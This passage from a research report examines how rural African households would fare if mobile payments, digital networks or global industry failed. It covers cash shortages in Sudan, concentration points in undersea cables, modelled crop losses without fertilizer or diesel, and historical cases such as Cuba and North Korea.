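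In both countries the banks had notes and the phone system still worked, so people could withdraw their money before they stopped using mobile payments. Switching to cash would be much harder if the phone system failed without warning.

**A trading centre without withdrawals.** In a hypothetical market village, shops serve 500 households during the hungry season, when farmers have little left to sell. Each household spends $12 a week, for a total of $6,000, of which $3,500 is paid by phone and $2,500 in notes. The shops use the phone money to buy grain, oil and soap from traders in town, so most of the notes keep circulating in the village.

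We also need to estimate the value of the notes in the village. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Mobile Payments* table shows that 621,389 active agents handled 693 billion shillings of deposits and withdrawals in March 2026. That is about $280 per agent per day, or $140 of withdrawals if deposits and withdrawals are equal. If the village has five agents who each hold a day's withdrawals in cash, and there is $800 in the shops and $6 in each home, it has $4,500 in notes.

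If phone payments stop, the shops need $3,500 in notes every week to pay the traders from town. The village would run out of cash in about nine days. But people would start hoarding notes well before then, so trade would shrink sooner. The agents couldn't help much, since their $700 comes to $1.40 per household.

Villagers could still trade with each other on credit, because they know who pays their debts. They couldn't easily do that with a lorry driver from 200 kilometres away. Relatives could bring cash by bus, but they would need to bring about $7 per household every week. After the harvest, traders would instead have to find the notes to buy villagers' maize.

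Parts of Sudan have been short of banknotes for years. New notes did not reach the areas that the Rapid Support Forces control (Radio Dabanga's *STPT*), so cash was scarce there even when payment apps worked. People who received money by app had to pay traders to change it into cash. In parts of Khartoum, the commission reached 30 percent during the 2024 blackout. At that rate, the $10 transfer that bought 11 days of maize would buy less than eight days' worth.

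Money in the app became worth less than cash. In El Geneina, West Darfur, 1,000 Chadian francs cost 24,000 Sudanese pounds in cash but 29,000 by app in September 2025, Darfur24 (2025) reported, so a pound in the app was worth about 17 percent less. In Al Daein, traders had charged commissions of up to 40 percent for cash. An RSF decree in April 2026 capped the commission at 15 percent, which led many traders to stop offering cash, according to STPT (2026), a group that monitors Sudan's economy.

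The cash shortage hurt farmers even where they had crops to sell. Cattle owners in El Daein went from trader to trader for more than a day to find one with enough cash (Radio Dabanga's *Cash crisis exacerbates famine in Darfur and Kordofan*). In El Gedaref, a big sorghum-growing state under army control, a limit on bank withdrawals raised farmers' costs by 20 to 30 percent, according to Radio Dabanga's *Sudan’s cash crisis threatens El Gedaref sorghum and millet harvest*. Many harvest workers there come from Ethiopia and South Sudan and can't open Sudanese bank accounts, so farmers without cash could not hire them (Radio Dabanga's *Farmers in El Gedaref face harvest crisis amid Sudan cash shortage*).

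Some people turned to barter. A vegetable seller in Central Darfur swapped bags of onions for bottles of oil, Darfur24 reported. In Dilling, a besieged town in South Kordofan, a civil servant who had not held a banknote for more than nine months exchanged a hoe and a chair for three bags of sorghum (Telegraph.ng's *With no cash, Sudanese turn to barter, credit*). The sorghum kept him fed, but a farmer who traded away her hoe would have trouble planting the next crop.

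Nigeria returned to cash quickly. In early 2023 its central bank withdrew most old naira notes before the banks had enough new ones. Bank apps buckled under the extra payments, street agents charged fees of 20 or 30 percent for cash, and some farmers' produce rotted because buyers had no notes. In March the Supreme Court ruled that the old notes were still legal, and Nigerians started spending them again. The notes already existed, so nobody had to print or deliver very much.

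Zimbabwe took longer to return to cash. By 2019 banknotes were so scarce that most people paid through EcoCash, a mobile money service, and some agents charged 40 percent or more to hand over cash. The central bank restricted withdrawals in 2019 and froze many agents' accounts in 2020. When Zimbabweans did return to notes, they mostly used US dollars, which came from exports, aid and relatives abroad. After a worldwide catastrophe, new dollars might stop coming in.

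New local notes could be just as hard to get, because most African countries have theirs printed abroad, mainly in Europe. Old notes might stay in use for a long time. Somalia's central bank collapsed with the government in 1991, but Somalis kept using its shillings for decades, even after nearly all the notes in circulation were counterfeit. They now use the worn notes mostly for small purchases and pay for larger purchases in dollars by phone.

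## How does digital infrastructure spread in these regions, and what new weak points does it bring?

Phone payments are often the first digital service a farming village relies on. Others tend to follow, and each one makes the village depend on distant companies, cables and computers.

### Who has coverage and who is online

The two main counts of people online measure different things. ITU, the UN's telecoms agency, includes anyone who uses the internet on any device. GSMA includes only people who use mobile internet on their own device, so its totals are lower.

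ITU (2026) estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 percent of humanity, now use the internet and 2 billion do not. It also revised its 2025 estimate of people offline from 2.2 billion to 2.1 billion. GSMA (2026) counts 4.8 billion users and 3.4 billion non-users. About 3.1 billion of the non-users live within range of a mobile broadband network, and roughly 300 million do not.

Rural Africa is much further behind. The table combines the figures above with the previous year's estimates from ITU's *The urban-rural divide remains wide in regions with low penetration* (2025) and The Guardian Nigeria's *Only 36% of Africa connected despite six billion global online population*. The coverage figures come from ITU's *Facts and Figures* (2024), GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025) and EconoTimes' *Africa’s Mobile Internet Use Trails Coverage by 64%, GSMA Says* (2026).

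| Population | Within range of mobile broadband (percent) | Online (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| World, 2026 | 97 | 76 |
| Rural people worldwide, 2026 | – | 63 |
| Low-income countries, 2026 | – | 32 |
| Rural people in low-income countries | About 70 (2024) | 14 (2025) |
| Africa, end of 2025 | 92 | 28, on their own device |
| Rural Africans, 2025 | – | 21 |
| Rural Nigerians, 2024 | 64 | – |
| Rural Congolese (DR Congo), 2024 | 24 | – |

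The 14 percent and 32 percent figures can't be compared closely because they come from different editions of estimates that ITU revises every year. Both still support the main point that only about three in ten of the Africans who could use mobile internet do so, and that most rural people in the poorest countries are offline.

### What arrives, and in what order

A 2G tower usually comes first. It carries calls and texts, which is enough for mobile money on a basic phone, so many villages had phone payments well before they had the internet. The ITU estimates that 57 percent of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone.

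Operators later add 3G or 4G equipment to existing towers. GSMA reports that most new coverage in poorer countries comes from these upgrades. Further expansion will be slower, because more than half of the people still out of range live where no operator has built anything, and a rural tower may earn a tenth as much as an urban one.

Smartphone ownership lags behind network coverage, mainly because of price. At the end of 2025 the cheapest internet-capable handset cost the poorest fifth of people in sub-Saharan Africa 76 percent of a month's income. AI data centres are buying so much memory that its price more than doubled in the six months or so to early 2026, then rose another 80 to 90 percent by the middle of the year, according to GSMA. Memory therefore costs at least 3.6 times what it did, and phone makers are passing the increase on to buyers. About 160 million people started using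 mobile internet in 2025, down from 190 million the year before. At the 2025 pace it would take 21 years to bring the remaining 3.4 billion online, even if the population stopped growing.

Satellite internet does not need cell towers. The biggest provider, Starlink, sells in more than 100 countries, but GSMA found that in 50 poorer countries a subscription cost 12 percent of the average income and the equipment cost nearly a month's income. For the poorest 40 percent, the equipment cost about two and a half months' income. A clinic, a school or a trader who sells access by the hour might buy a dish, but few farming families would.

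Governments then run public programs on these networks. Ethiopia has been registering tens of millions of people for a digital ID called Fayda, and India uses its own, Aadhaar, to check who may collect subsidized grain. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar tested the Indian system in the state of Jharkhand, where shopkeepers began checking customers' fingerprints against a central database. The checks alone did not reduce theft, and they cut the grain received by about a tenth for the 23 percent of beneficiaries who had not registered an ID beforehand. A family that has never been online can now lose part of its ration because a fingerprint reader finds no match or a shop has no signal.

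The newest digital service in these regions is AI advice for farmers, which can reach some households without smartphones. In Malawi, the charity Opportunity International runs Ulangizi, a chatbot that answers questions in Chichewa over WhatsApp, and agents bring a phone to farmers who don't have one. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers.

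We have better evidence on older phone services than on chatbots. In 2019, Raissa Fabregas, Michael Kremer and Frank Schilbach combined trials of farming advice given by phone and found that it raised yields by about 4 percent. For maize yielding two tonnes a hectare, that is an extra 80 kilograms, about as much as an average African plot would lose per hectare if its fertilizer fell by a quarter.

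### How fast it can happen

Abungu and colleagues describe Myanmar's rapid move online, from almost nobody to 44 percent of the population in nine years. For most of the military era, a SIM card cost hundreds of dollars or more. The government then licensed two foreign operators, which began selling SIM cards for about $1.50 in 2014, and most new users went straight to smartphones. A region could therefore stop being weakly digitized in less time than many governments take to write and fund a disaster plan.

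The Democratic Republic of Congo is now digitizing quickly, although so far mostly by extending coverage. The share of Congolese living out of range of mobile broadband fell from 46 to 32 percent during 2024, so about 14 million people gained coverage in one year. They probably live mostly in and near towns, since only 24 percent of rural people have coverage. GSMA forecasts 15 million new mobile internet users there between 2025 and 2030, about one Congolese in seven (Tech Africa News, *Today's Bulletin*, 2026). In Africa outside the Mediterranean countries, about half of people lived out of range in 2014 (News Central, *Just 9% of Africans Lack Internet Coverage*, 2026).

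### Why offline farmers depend on computers

Most Malawians are offline, but nearly every bag of urea they spread depends on several computers to reach them. The table follows a typical shipment.

| Step | What the computers do | What people could do without them |
|---|---|---|
| The importer pays a foreign supplier | Banks exchange secure messages and the central bank releases dollars | Very little, unless the supplier gives credit |
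| The port unloads the ship | Software assigns berths and tracks cargo | Work from paper lists, more slowly |
| Customs clears the load | A database works out the duty and issues a release | Use paper forms, if staff still have them |
| A lorry fills up | A fuel depot's controls meter and pump the diesel | Open valves by hand, where the equipment allows it |
| A poor farmer claims the subsidy | The seller checks a national ID | Use a printed list, if somebody made one |

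Payment is the hardest of these to replace. A clerk can release a lorry with pen and paper, but a foreign supplier will not ship urea based on a phone call from a stranger.

Attackers have already interrupted several of these steps. In July 2021 ransomware, which locks a victim's files until somebody pays, hit Transnet, the state company that runs South Africa's ports. Its container terminals, including Durban, the largest, switched to paper and took more than a week to resume normal work. Zambia, Zimbabwe and other landlocked countries receive goods through Durban. In December 2023 an attack on Lesotho's central bank interrupted payments between the country's banks. In January 2025, in the middle of the growing season, hackers took down the systems of South Africa's weather service.

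Afghanistan shows what a mostly offline population can lose when its networks are cut off. On 29 September 2025 the Taliban cut off the internet and most phone service across the country for about two days. Few Afghans outside the cities use the internet, but banks stopped working, airlines cancelled flights, and aid agencies lost contact with their staff in the east, where an earthquake had killed more than 2,000 people a month earlier. The outage was too short for shops to run out of food, but it showed that money, transport and aid all depended on the same few links.

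### Where the traffic concentrates

Most of a country's international traffic travels through undersea fibre cables, which come ashore at a small number of landing stations. Operators buy space on two or more cables so that one can take over when another fails. In *Disjoint in Name Only*, Sahoo and Acharya (2026) mapped 68 cable systems on 12 routes between continents and checked whether pairs of cables serving the same route came ashore within the same 25-kilometre zone. On two routes every pair did, and on the others at least 31 percent of pairs did.

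Two cables that land close together can survive the same accident, so this measure counts shared exposure rather than shared failures. But the rule correctly identified ten of the eleven pairs of cables documented as damaged together in 2024. Another method, which looked for shared damage by finding routes that vanished within the same minute, was dropped because it found none of the 12 known cases tested.

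A second cable gives an operator much less backup for the same money if some accidents hit both cables at once. Suppose each cable is out of service 5 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, both are down 0.25 percent of the time, or about one day a year. If a fifth of each cable's downtime comes from shared accidents, both are down for a little over four days a year.

On land, there are also few phone companies to choose from. Liberia and Malawi each have two mobile operators of any size. Their networks often share towers, and rural towers usually pass calls to each other by microwave radio in a chain, so one tower's failure can cut off every village beyond it. Many places in Congo and Nigeria have no clear line of sight between towers, so only a satellite link would work there. These links have cost up to ten times as much as microwave.

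Only a quarter of mobile phone towers in rural sub-Saharan Africa run directly on grid electricity. The others rely on an unreliable grid connection, a small local grid, or their own supply, which is often a diesel generator. An off-grid tower might burn 40 litres a day, so a full 1,000-litre tank would last less than four weeks. Thieves also steal the diesel. A country that ran out of imported fuel would therefore start to lose phone service and mobile money within about a month, even without a cyberattack. Solar panels and batteries are slowly reducing this dependence on diesel.

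Banks, aid agencies and ministries in these regions run much of their software on cloud services from American companies, whose nearest data centres are often in South Africa or Europe. Starlink's satellites don't depend on local cables or towers, but one company runs the whole network through one control system. On 24 July 2025 a failure in its internal software took the service down worldwide for about two and a half hours.

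### What recent failures show

On 14 March 2024, a suspected underwater rock slide off Côte d'Ivoire broke four submarine cables at about the same place. *Undersea cable failures cause Internet disruptions for multiple African countries* (Tomé and Belson, 2024) reports disruption in 13 countries starting around 05:00 UTC. One cable was back in service by 6 April, and the Internet Society's *2024 West Africa Submarine Cable Outage Report* (2024) gives 16 May, nine weeks after the break, as the latest expected repair date for the last one.

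The effects depended on what other connections each country had. Côte d'Ivoire went almost completely offline, keeping only one cable that took a different path. Liberia, Gambia and Guinea each had a single cable, and it was among the four. Togo and Nigeria could use Equiano, a newer Google cable that doesn't land in Côte d'Ivoire, and its traffic rose fourfold as neighbouring countries used its capacity through overland links. Landlocked Niger stayed online by fibre through Burkina Faso to Benin and by the old satellite links it had kept.

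The breaks also disrupted service in countries whose own cables were intact. Microsoft said on its status page, quoted by the Internet Society, that the breaks had cut capacity to its South African data centres. Some customers elsewhere in Africa could not use its office software until the company rerouted traffic later that day.

Cable cuts in the Red Sea less than three weeks earlier had caused no reported outages in Africa, because other routes had room for the traffic. Seacom, an operator in eastern and southern Africa, lost its Red Sea link in those cuts, then lost its partners' western routes and had to move traffic to the Equiano cable. In May 2024 the two main cables along the east coast, Seacom and EASSy, failed at the same time, which slowed or stopped the internet in several countries from Kenya to Malawi. More breaks near Jeddah in September 2025 mostly slowed traffic between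 Europe and Asia.

The 2024 outages were accidents or side effects of a war, and engineers could work on them one at a time. About 100 cable faults happen worldwide in a normal year, and in 2024 only one repair ship was permanently stationed in Africa. An attacker would target the shared landing zones and could return after each repair, so an AI-assisted attack could probably do at least as much damage as the 2024 outages.

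Governments cause longer outages than rock slides do. The campaign group Access Now counted 21 internet shutdowns in 15 African countries in 2024. In Tigray, a largely rural region of Ethiopia, most people had no phone or internet service for most of the two-year war that began in November 2020, and the banks closed for about 18 months. Hunger there had several causes, including a blockade of food and fertilizer, so it is hard to tell how much the blackout contributed. The effect is clearer in Myanmar, where the government cut mobile internet in parts of Rakhine and Chin states in June 2019. A year later, Human Rights Watch reported that some villagers there had still not heard of COVID-19.

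Poor regions have escaped some digital failures. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and some hospitals postponed operations. Most of Africa was little affected, though customers of a large South African bank had trouble paying for some hours. CrowdStrike sells an expensive product, mostly to big organizations, so places with few big organizations had few computers running it. China has a great many computers, but it also came through almost unharmed because it made little use of CrowdStrike.

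In June 2017, malware that Russia had aimed at Ukraine wiped the computers of Maersk, a Danish shipping company that runs ports around the world. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* that its staff searched for a surviving copy of the data that controlled access to its network and found one in Ghana, where a power cut had knocked the office offline before the malware arrived. The connection from Ghana was so slow that sending the data would have taken days, so an employee carried the disk by plane.

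The power cut that saved Maersk's network was luck, and the company needed an airline and a well-staffed office in England to benefit from it. The case therefore doesn't show that bad infrastructure protects a region.

### Software flaws and missing staff

Attackers also have more software flaws to choose from. More than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Only about 1.4 percent are used in attacks, but that share has hardly changed, so the number used has also doubled, to about 1,400.

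Repairs are not keeping up with the discovery of software flaws. Anthropic, an AI company, publishes a ledger of flaws its models have found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that a critical review by VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Some of the 4,866 may be trivial, and maintainers may have fixed some without telling anyone.

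After a software flaw is fixed, someone still has to install the update. A big bank has a team for this, but a fuel depot or a district office may have one technician with other duties. Some of its computers run versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer updates for free, and pirated copies may not update at all. A patch can also increase the risk for those who are slow to install it, because attackers can study it to find the flaw in the old version, and AI shortens the time they need to turn that knowledge into an attack.

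Small operators can rent software from a cloud company that installs the fixes itself. This replaces one weak point with another, but it is probably worthwhile for a three-person office. AI tools that find flaws can also help an overworked technician. I don't expect these tools to close the gap soon, because the technician still needs the time and authority to shut the system down for an update.

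### Do the new links help more than they hurt?

Phones have made life in remote places safer in many everyday ways. The economist Jenny Aker found that as phone coverage spread in Niger between 2001 and 2006, differences in grain prices between markets fell by 10 to 16 percent, because traders could find out where grain was scarce before loading a lorry. This matters in the hungry season because rural families in Niger buy most of their food. A phone also lets a miller order a part without a day's journey. People also get warnings by phone, and the Peruvian river communities that had a radiophone took precautions against COVID-19 sooner than those without one.

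A new link makes a village safer when it adds to what was there before. Niger's satellite connection was useful in March 2024 because nobody had switched it off when fibre arrived. Replacing the old system creates a weak point, as when a bank closes its branch because customers have phones, or a ministry stops printing the list of farmers who qualify for fertilizer. Governments and companies short of cash will usually replace the old system anyway, because doing so saves money every year and a backup is useful only in a bad year.

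Basic phones could also lose service as operators close older networks. By the end of 2024, operators in 75 countries had shut down 169 of them to make room for newer ones. If an African operator turned off 2G before its customers could afford smartphones, some villages would lose even calls and mobile money. GSMA reports that South Africa is the only sub-Saharan country with plans to close both 2G and 3G, so this is a risk for the 2030s rather than for now.

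The benefits of AI farming advice seem to outweigh its risks at present, because few farmers rely on it and those who do still know how to grow maize without it. That could change if a ministry stopped hiring the government advisers who visit villages, since a chatbot on a foreign server would be the only adviser left once they had retired. It could also change if millions of farmers planted on the date that one system recommends. A wrong forecast today ruins some fields, but other farmers nearby have followed their own judgment and planted earlier or later. If everyone got the same wrong date, whether through error or tampering, a whole district could lose its seed at once, and fewer neighbours would have any to spare.

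## What would be left to eat if industry failed everywhere?

If electricity, factories and long-distance transport failed worldwide, farmers would lose access to fertilizer, diesel and purchased grain within a year or two, and so would everyone they trade with. In a more limited shortage, a farmer who can't get fertilizer can usually still buy grain, and one who can't get diesel may still have stored fertilizer.

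Researchers have studied this since the 1980s, when *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume II* examined how much farms would grow without human inputs, even if the climate stayed normal. Much of the recent work comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a small American nonprofit. Its paper *How catastrophes impact access to food* lists the main ways to lose industry: electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions, which damage electronics; pandemics that keep essential workers at home; and cyberattacks, which ALLFED expects to become more dangerous as AI improves. *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures* (Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues, 2025) includes AI itself among the threats to the world's food.

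### A model of harvests without industry

The most detailed estimate comes from Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*. They divided the world's farmland into cells about nine kilometres across and collected yields from around 2010 for wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which supply 57 percent of the calories people eat. For each cell they also collected the nitrogen and pesticides farmers applied, the share of land under irrigation, whether farmers used machines, and the type of climate and soil. They then fitted an equation of this form for each crop:

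ln(expected yield) = *a* + *b*₁ × nitrogen + *b*₂ × pesticides + *b*₃ × irrigation + *b*₄ × machinery + climate and soil terms

The logarithm means each input multiplies the yield instead of adding a fixed number of kilograms. If losing irrigation cut a yield by 20 percent and losing machinery cut it by 30 percent, losing both would leave 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent, of the original yield. In the fitted model, going from full irrigation to none lowers maize yields by 40 percent, and farming without machines lowers soybean yields by 36 percent.

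To simulate a disaster, Moersdorf and colleagues changed the inputs and used the equation to predict new yields. In the first year, powered irrigation stops, but the world's diesel stocks keep tractors running. Farmers share out leftover fertilizer and pesticides, about a tenth of the normal supply. People slaughter most livestock for food and keep the animals that can work. From the second year there is no diesel, manufactured fertilizer or pesticide. Manure from one working animal per five hectares supplies the remaining nitrogen, about 8 kilograms per hectare.

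| Crop or continent | Yield lost in the first year (percent) | Yield lost in later years (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37 | 48 |
| Maize | 30 | 48 |
| Rice | 32 | 35 |
| Soybeans | 15 | 42 |
| Africa | About 26 | About 26 |
| Asia | About 32 | About 32 |
| Europe and South America | About 25 | About 44 |
| North America and Oceania | About 30 | About 48 |

*The figures for Africa and Asia are averages over both periods, which differ little there.*

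These losses would be far outside modern experience. World crop production has not fallen more than about 5.5 percent below its trend in any year since 1961 (Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, 2026, *The largest crop production shocks*). If industry failed everywhere, the heaviest losses, up to 75 percent, would be in places with highly industrialized farming, such as central Europe. African farmers would lose least because they use the fewest industrial inputs.

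### How far to trust the African figure

The 26 percent figure is an average weighted by production, so Africa's most productive farms count for more. The areas where the model projects heavy maize losses include the Nile region and South Africa, where farmers rely on irrigation or machines. A farmer who works with a hoe and uses no fertilizer or irrigation might lose almost none of the harvest.

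The data on poorer farms are thin, however. The maps of machinery and pesticide use cover much less of Africa than of other continents, and Moersdorf and colleagues had to drop the cells without data. They also dropped every cell with less than 100 hectares of the crop being studied, which removed between 44 and 72 percent of all cells but no more than 3.2 percent of world production. This cutoff makes sense for a study of the world's food supply, but it leaves out the scattered plots that feed many remote families.

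The model also overestimates yields on the poorest land. For example, a field might produce 800 kilograms of maize per hectare, while the model predicts 1,200 with the farmer's present inputs and 1,000 without them. Losing the inputs should then reduce the yield by 17 percent. The study instead compares the predicted 1,000 with the actual 800, which looks like a gain of 25 percent. Moersdorf and colleagues considered gains unrealistic in such a disaster and set them all to zero, so this field would show no loss. Removing the false gains raises the average loss, but it still leaves out the real losses on such fields.

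The model leaves out seed. A farmer who has to replant seed saved from hybrid maize loses about a quarter of the remaining crop, so a 26 percent loss becomes about 45 percent. The model also assumes that transport can still deliver the remaining inputs and distribute food, and that somebody makes hand tools and animal-drawn equipment. A shortage of tools would matter less in Africa, where most farmers already own a hoe.

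Losses on African smallholdings could therefore range from nearly nothing to about 45 percent, depending on what the farmer buys now. The 26 percent figure is a reasonable middle value, though it does not measure losses in any particular village.

### Newer models

Ahvo, Heino and colleagues (2023) reached similar conclusions about geography in the same month. *Agricultural input shocks affect crop yields more in the high-yielding areas* uses machine learning to estimate that halving all inputs would cut world maize production by up to 26 percent and wheat by up to 21 percent, with the worst losses in the breadbaskets. Support from a separate team is useful because four of the five people behind the Moersdorf model work with ALLFED, as do many of those who have built on it.

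*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) applies the Moersdorf yields to a model of world food trade. In the model, most countries lose 20 to 30 percent of their wheat imports, and some African and European countries lose 40 to 60 percent. But the model assumes that a country whose yields fall by 30 percent cuts its exports by 30 percent. A government facing hunger at home would probably cut them by much more, and ships would need fuel and working ports. Real imports would therefore be well below what the model predicts.

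Transport within a country is harder to model. *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* describes a model that connects the power grid, fuel, internet, transport and workers. The paper checks the model against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts, but Venezuela could still import fuel and spare parts, so conditions there were milder than they would be if industry failed everywhere.

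A complete loss of industry is also the worst case. In another recent model, summarized by ALLFED, a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could destroy 3 percent of the world's industry, and broken supply chains could cut industrial output by up to 25 percent. That would be a severe depression, but most factories would still be working.

### What one family would have left

The share of its normal calories that a family would still have is roughly:

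calories left = *s*(1 − *l*) + (1 − *s*)*m*

If a family grows a share *s* of its calories, loses a share *l* of its harvest, and still receives a share *m* of the food it normally buys, it has *s*(1 − *l*) + (1 − *s*)*m* of its usual calories. Rural Ethiopians, who are among the least market-dependent people surveyed, grow about 58 percent of their calories. If they lost 26 percent of their harvest and could buy nothing, they would have 0.58 × 0.74, or about 43 percent, of their usual calories. With the same harvest loss and half of their bought food, they would have about 64 percent.

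People need about 2,100 kilocalories a day. Ethiopians in that survey ate 2,559 on average, so 43 percent is about 1,100 and 64 percent is about 1,640. In an American experiment in 1944 and 1945, the physiologist Ancel Keys put 36 healthy young men on about half their normal diet for six months, and they lost roughly a quarter of their weight. An Ethiopian family on 43 percent would be worse off than those volunteers, and would have children to feed and fields to dig.

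The table repeats the calculation for families who grow different shares of their food, with the same 26 percent harvest loss.

| Share of calories the family grows | Nothing bought arrives | A quarter arrives | Half arrives | 74 percent arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 74 | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| 58 percent (rural Ethiopia) | 43 | 53 | 64 | 74 |
| 42 percent | 31 | 46 | 60 | 74 |
| 30 percent | 22 | 40 | 57 | 74 |

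*Percent of normal calories left.*

In the last column, trade spreads the harvest loss equally, so every family has 74 percent of its usual food, however much it grows. For Ethiopians, that is about 1,900 kilocalories a day. They would be hungry, but most could probably survive. The first and last columns differ only in how much food people can move and sell.

Equal sharing is unlikely, because farmers feed their own families first. If a farm that used to sell half its crop loses 26 percent of its harvest, it can sell only 48 percent as much as before. With the same loss, a farm that used to sell a quarter has nothing left to sell. In a district of small farms, it is therefore optimistic to assume that people could buy half as much food as usual, even before accounting for the difficulty of transporting it.

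Many families could eat some of the crops they normally sell. Suppose an Ethiopian family usually sells grain containing a tenth as many calories as it eats. If it kept that grain, the formula would become (0.58 + 0.10) × 0.74 + 0.42*m*, and the family would have 50 percent of its normal calories without buying any food, up from 43 percent.

A farming family would have more to eat if it kept the grain it used to sell, but its neighbours had been buying some of that grain. The district as a whole would have more food only if the grain normally went to a city or abroad. Coffee and tobacco growers would have nothing extra to eat until they had replanted with food crops.

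Existing food stocks would help for a while. Jehn and colleagues' study of crop shocks cites an estimate that Africa and parts of Asia hold about six months' food. Shared evenly, that would cover a 36 percent shortfall for about 17 months, or a 57 percent one for about 10 months. But some of the stocks are in government and traders' warehouses, often in towns, where hungry residents would reach them first.

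### Cuba and North Korea

The closest real cases are Cuba and North Korea, which farmed with tractors, fertilizer and cheap fuel from the Soviet bloc until they lost most of that support around 1990. In *Peak Oil Futures*, Friedrichs studies them as examples of how countries respond to losing roughly a fifth or more of their oil.

*Childhood Atopic Diseases and Early Life Circumstances* reports that Cuba, which had been importing about half of its food, lost 80 percent of its foreign trade and 40 percent of its available calories. Surveys in Havana and Cienfuegos found that people's daily intake fell 36 percent, from 2,899 kilocalories in 1988 to 1,863 in 1993, according to *Lifestyle Risk Factors and Cardiovascular Disease in Cubans and Cuban Americans*. A 1997 study by Garfield and Santana, included in the review *Economic Sanctions Affecting Household Food and Nutrition Security*, gives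 a much smaller fall of 18 percent and estimates that food imports halved.

These figures can be used to check the formula for a whole country. Cuba grew half its food and still received half its usual imports, so Cubans would have had 75 percent of their usual calories if harvests had not fallen. A 22 percent harvest loss lowers that to 64 percent, which matches the city surveys. The 18 percent estimate would fit only if harvests had grown or Cuba had depended less on imports than the other sources indicate. Harvests shrank in those years, so the larger estimates look more plausible.

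Cubans lost weight, and vitamin shortages led to an epidemic of nerve damage that affected eyesight. Tuberculosis also increased, but there was no mass starvation. The government kept rationing food, city people planted vegetables on empty lots, and farmers went back to oxen. Cuba also still had half its food imports, which a worldwide industrial failure would have stopped.

North Korea's famine followed a steep rise in energy costs, then floods, then the collapse of the state's food distribution system, according to *North Korea and the International Politics of Famine*. Feffer (2008) writes in *Mother Earth's Triple Whammy. North Korea as a Global Crisis Canary* that as much as 10 percent of the population died. Demographers who later used census data made lower estimates, mostly between 240,000 and one million deaths, or about 1 to 5 percent of the population.

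A report from the United States Institute of Peace attributes 15 to 20 percent of the food shortage to natural disasters such as the floods and the rest to collective farming. The state also took grain from the countryside. In the mid-1990s it cut the amount farm families could keep from 167 to 107 kilograms per person a year. The lower amount provides only about 1,050 kilocalories a day. Many farmers responded by hiding part of the harvest.

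Hunger was worst in the industrial cities of the northeast, where people had little land and depended on rations. This supports the idea that farmers do better than townspeople when industry fails. But it also shows that living near farmland does not protect people from hunger if an army or government can take the crop.

Russia got through the same period with much less hunger. Its poverty rate rose from 12 to 46 percent between 1992 and 1998, but calorie intake stayed about the same, according to *Food security and nutrition in the Russian Federation*. Russia still had its own oil and gas, and millions of families grew potatoes on garden plots.

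All three countries could trade with countries whose industry still worked, or ask them for help. North Korea received large amounts of food aid from 1995.

### Farming during a war

The estimated 26 percent loss assumes that farmers stay on their land and can work it safely, which is often impossible in war. Jehn and colleagues identified each country's worst crop year between 1961 and 2023, relative to its own trend. When conflict was the main cause, production fell by 27 percent on average, and by more than 70 percent in the worst cases. Conflict caused a larger share of these worst years in Africa than on any other continent.

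The model's 26 percent for Africa is close to that average. Several southern African countries have had far worse losses from drought, such as Zimbabwe in 1992, when production fell by 70 percent. They got through because the bad year ended and food came from elsewhere. African harvests also tend to be poor when the rest of the world's are good, which has made imports easier to find. If industry failed everywhere, harvests would fall everywhere at once, with no recovery in sight.

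Sudan shows that fighting can quickly do more damage to harvests than a loss of inputs. FAO estimated that the country's 2023 grain harvest, the first after the war began, was 46 percent smaller than the previous year's. In Darfur and Kordofan, where many people farm by hand, it was about 80 percent below average. Farmers there had also lost access to fuel and credit, but many had fled or were afraid to go to their fields.

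Farmers who stay also change what they plant. The economists María Alejandra Arias, Ana María Ibáñez and Andrés Zambrano found that Colombian households living with armed groups moved from perennial crops to seasonal crops and pasture. Seasonal crops tie up less money and are easier to abandon. This shift would help feed people in a disaster, though livestock are easy to steal.

Any estimate of how much fighting would break out is guesswork. Luisa Rodriguez, in an analysis funded by the Forethought Foundation, expects groups with weapons to seize food stocks and kill rivals or let them starve, until so few people remain that there is enough for everyone. She notes that people mostly cooperate after natural disasters. But they can expect help to arrive, unlike the survivors of a global collapse.

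That description fits cities and warehouses better than remote villages, where there is less food to steal and it is more scattered. But grain is easy to take in the weeks after harvest. During Russia's civil war, the Bolshevik government sent armed detachments to the villages to requisition grain, and peasants responded by sowing less. Thefts in one year could therefore reduce a region's harvest the next.

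### People leaving the cities

Many city dwellers who could not buy food would go to relatives in the countryside. Petrograd lost about two-thirds of its population between 1917 and 1920, as people died or left for villages and other towns. On Zambia's Copperbelt, some towns shrank in the 1990s after the mining industry declined and families went back to farming.

Distance would offer less protection than it seems to. A person who carries 10 kilograms of maize meal and eats 0.6 kilograms a day has food for about 17 days, enough to walk more than 300 kilometres at 20 kilometres a day if there is water along the way. Many African smallholders live within that distance of a large town.

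About 550 million people live in sub-Saharan Africa's towns and cities, and roughly 700 million live in the countryside. If a quarter of the townspeople moved to villages and survived, the rural population would grow by about 20 percent. An Ethiopian-style household with 64 percent of its normal calories would then have about 53 percent. The arrivals might also bring disease.

In a good year, Masozi Takondwa Moyo's half-acre in northern Malawi grows enough maize to feed six people for about nine months. If four relatives moved in, the same harvest would last a little over five months.

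Newcomers need food, but they can also dig, weed and guard crops, and a shortage of labour limits how much land many hoe farmers can plant. In parts of Zambia and central Africa, where land is plentiful, a family that arrived before the rains with seed and a hoe might grow most of its own food, but Rwanda and southern Malawi have hardly any spare land.

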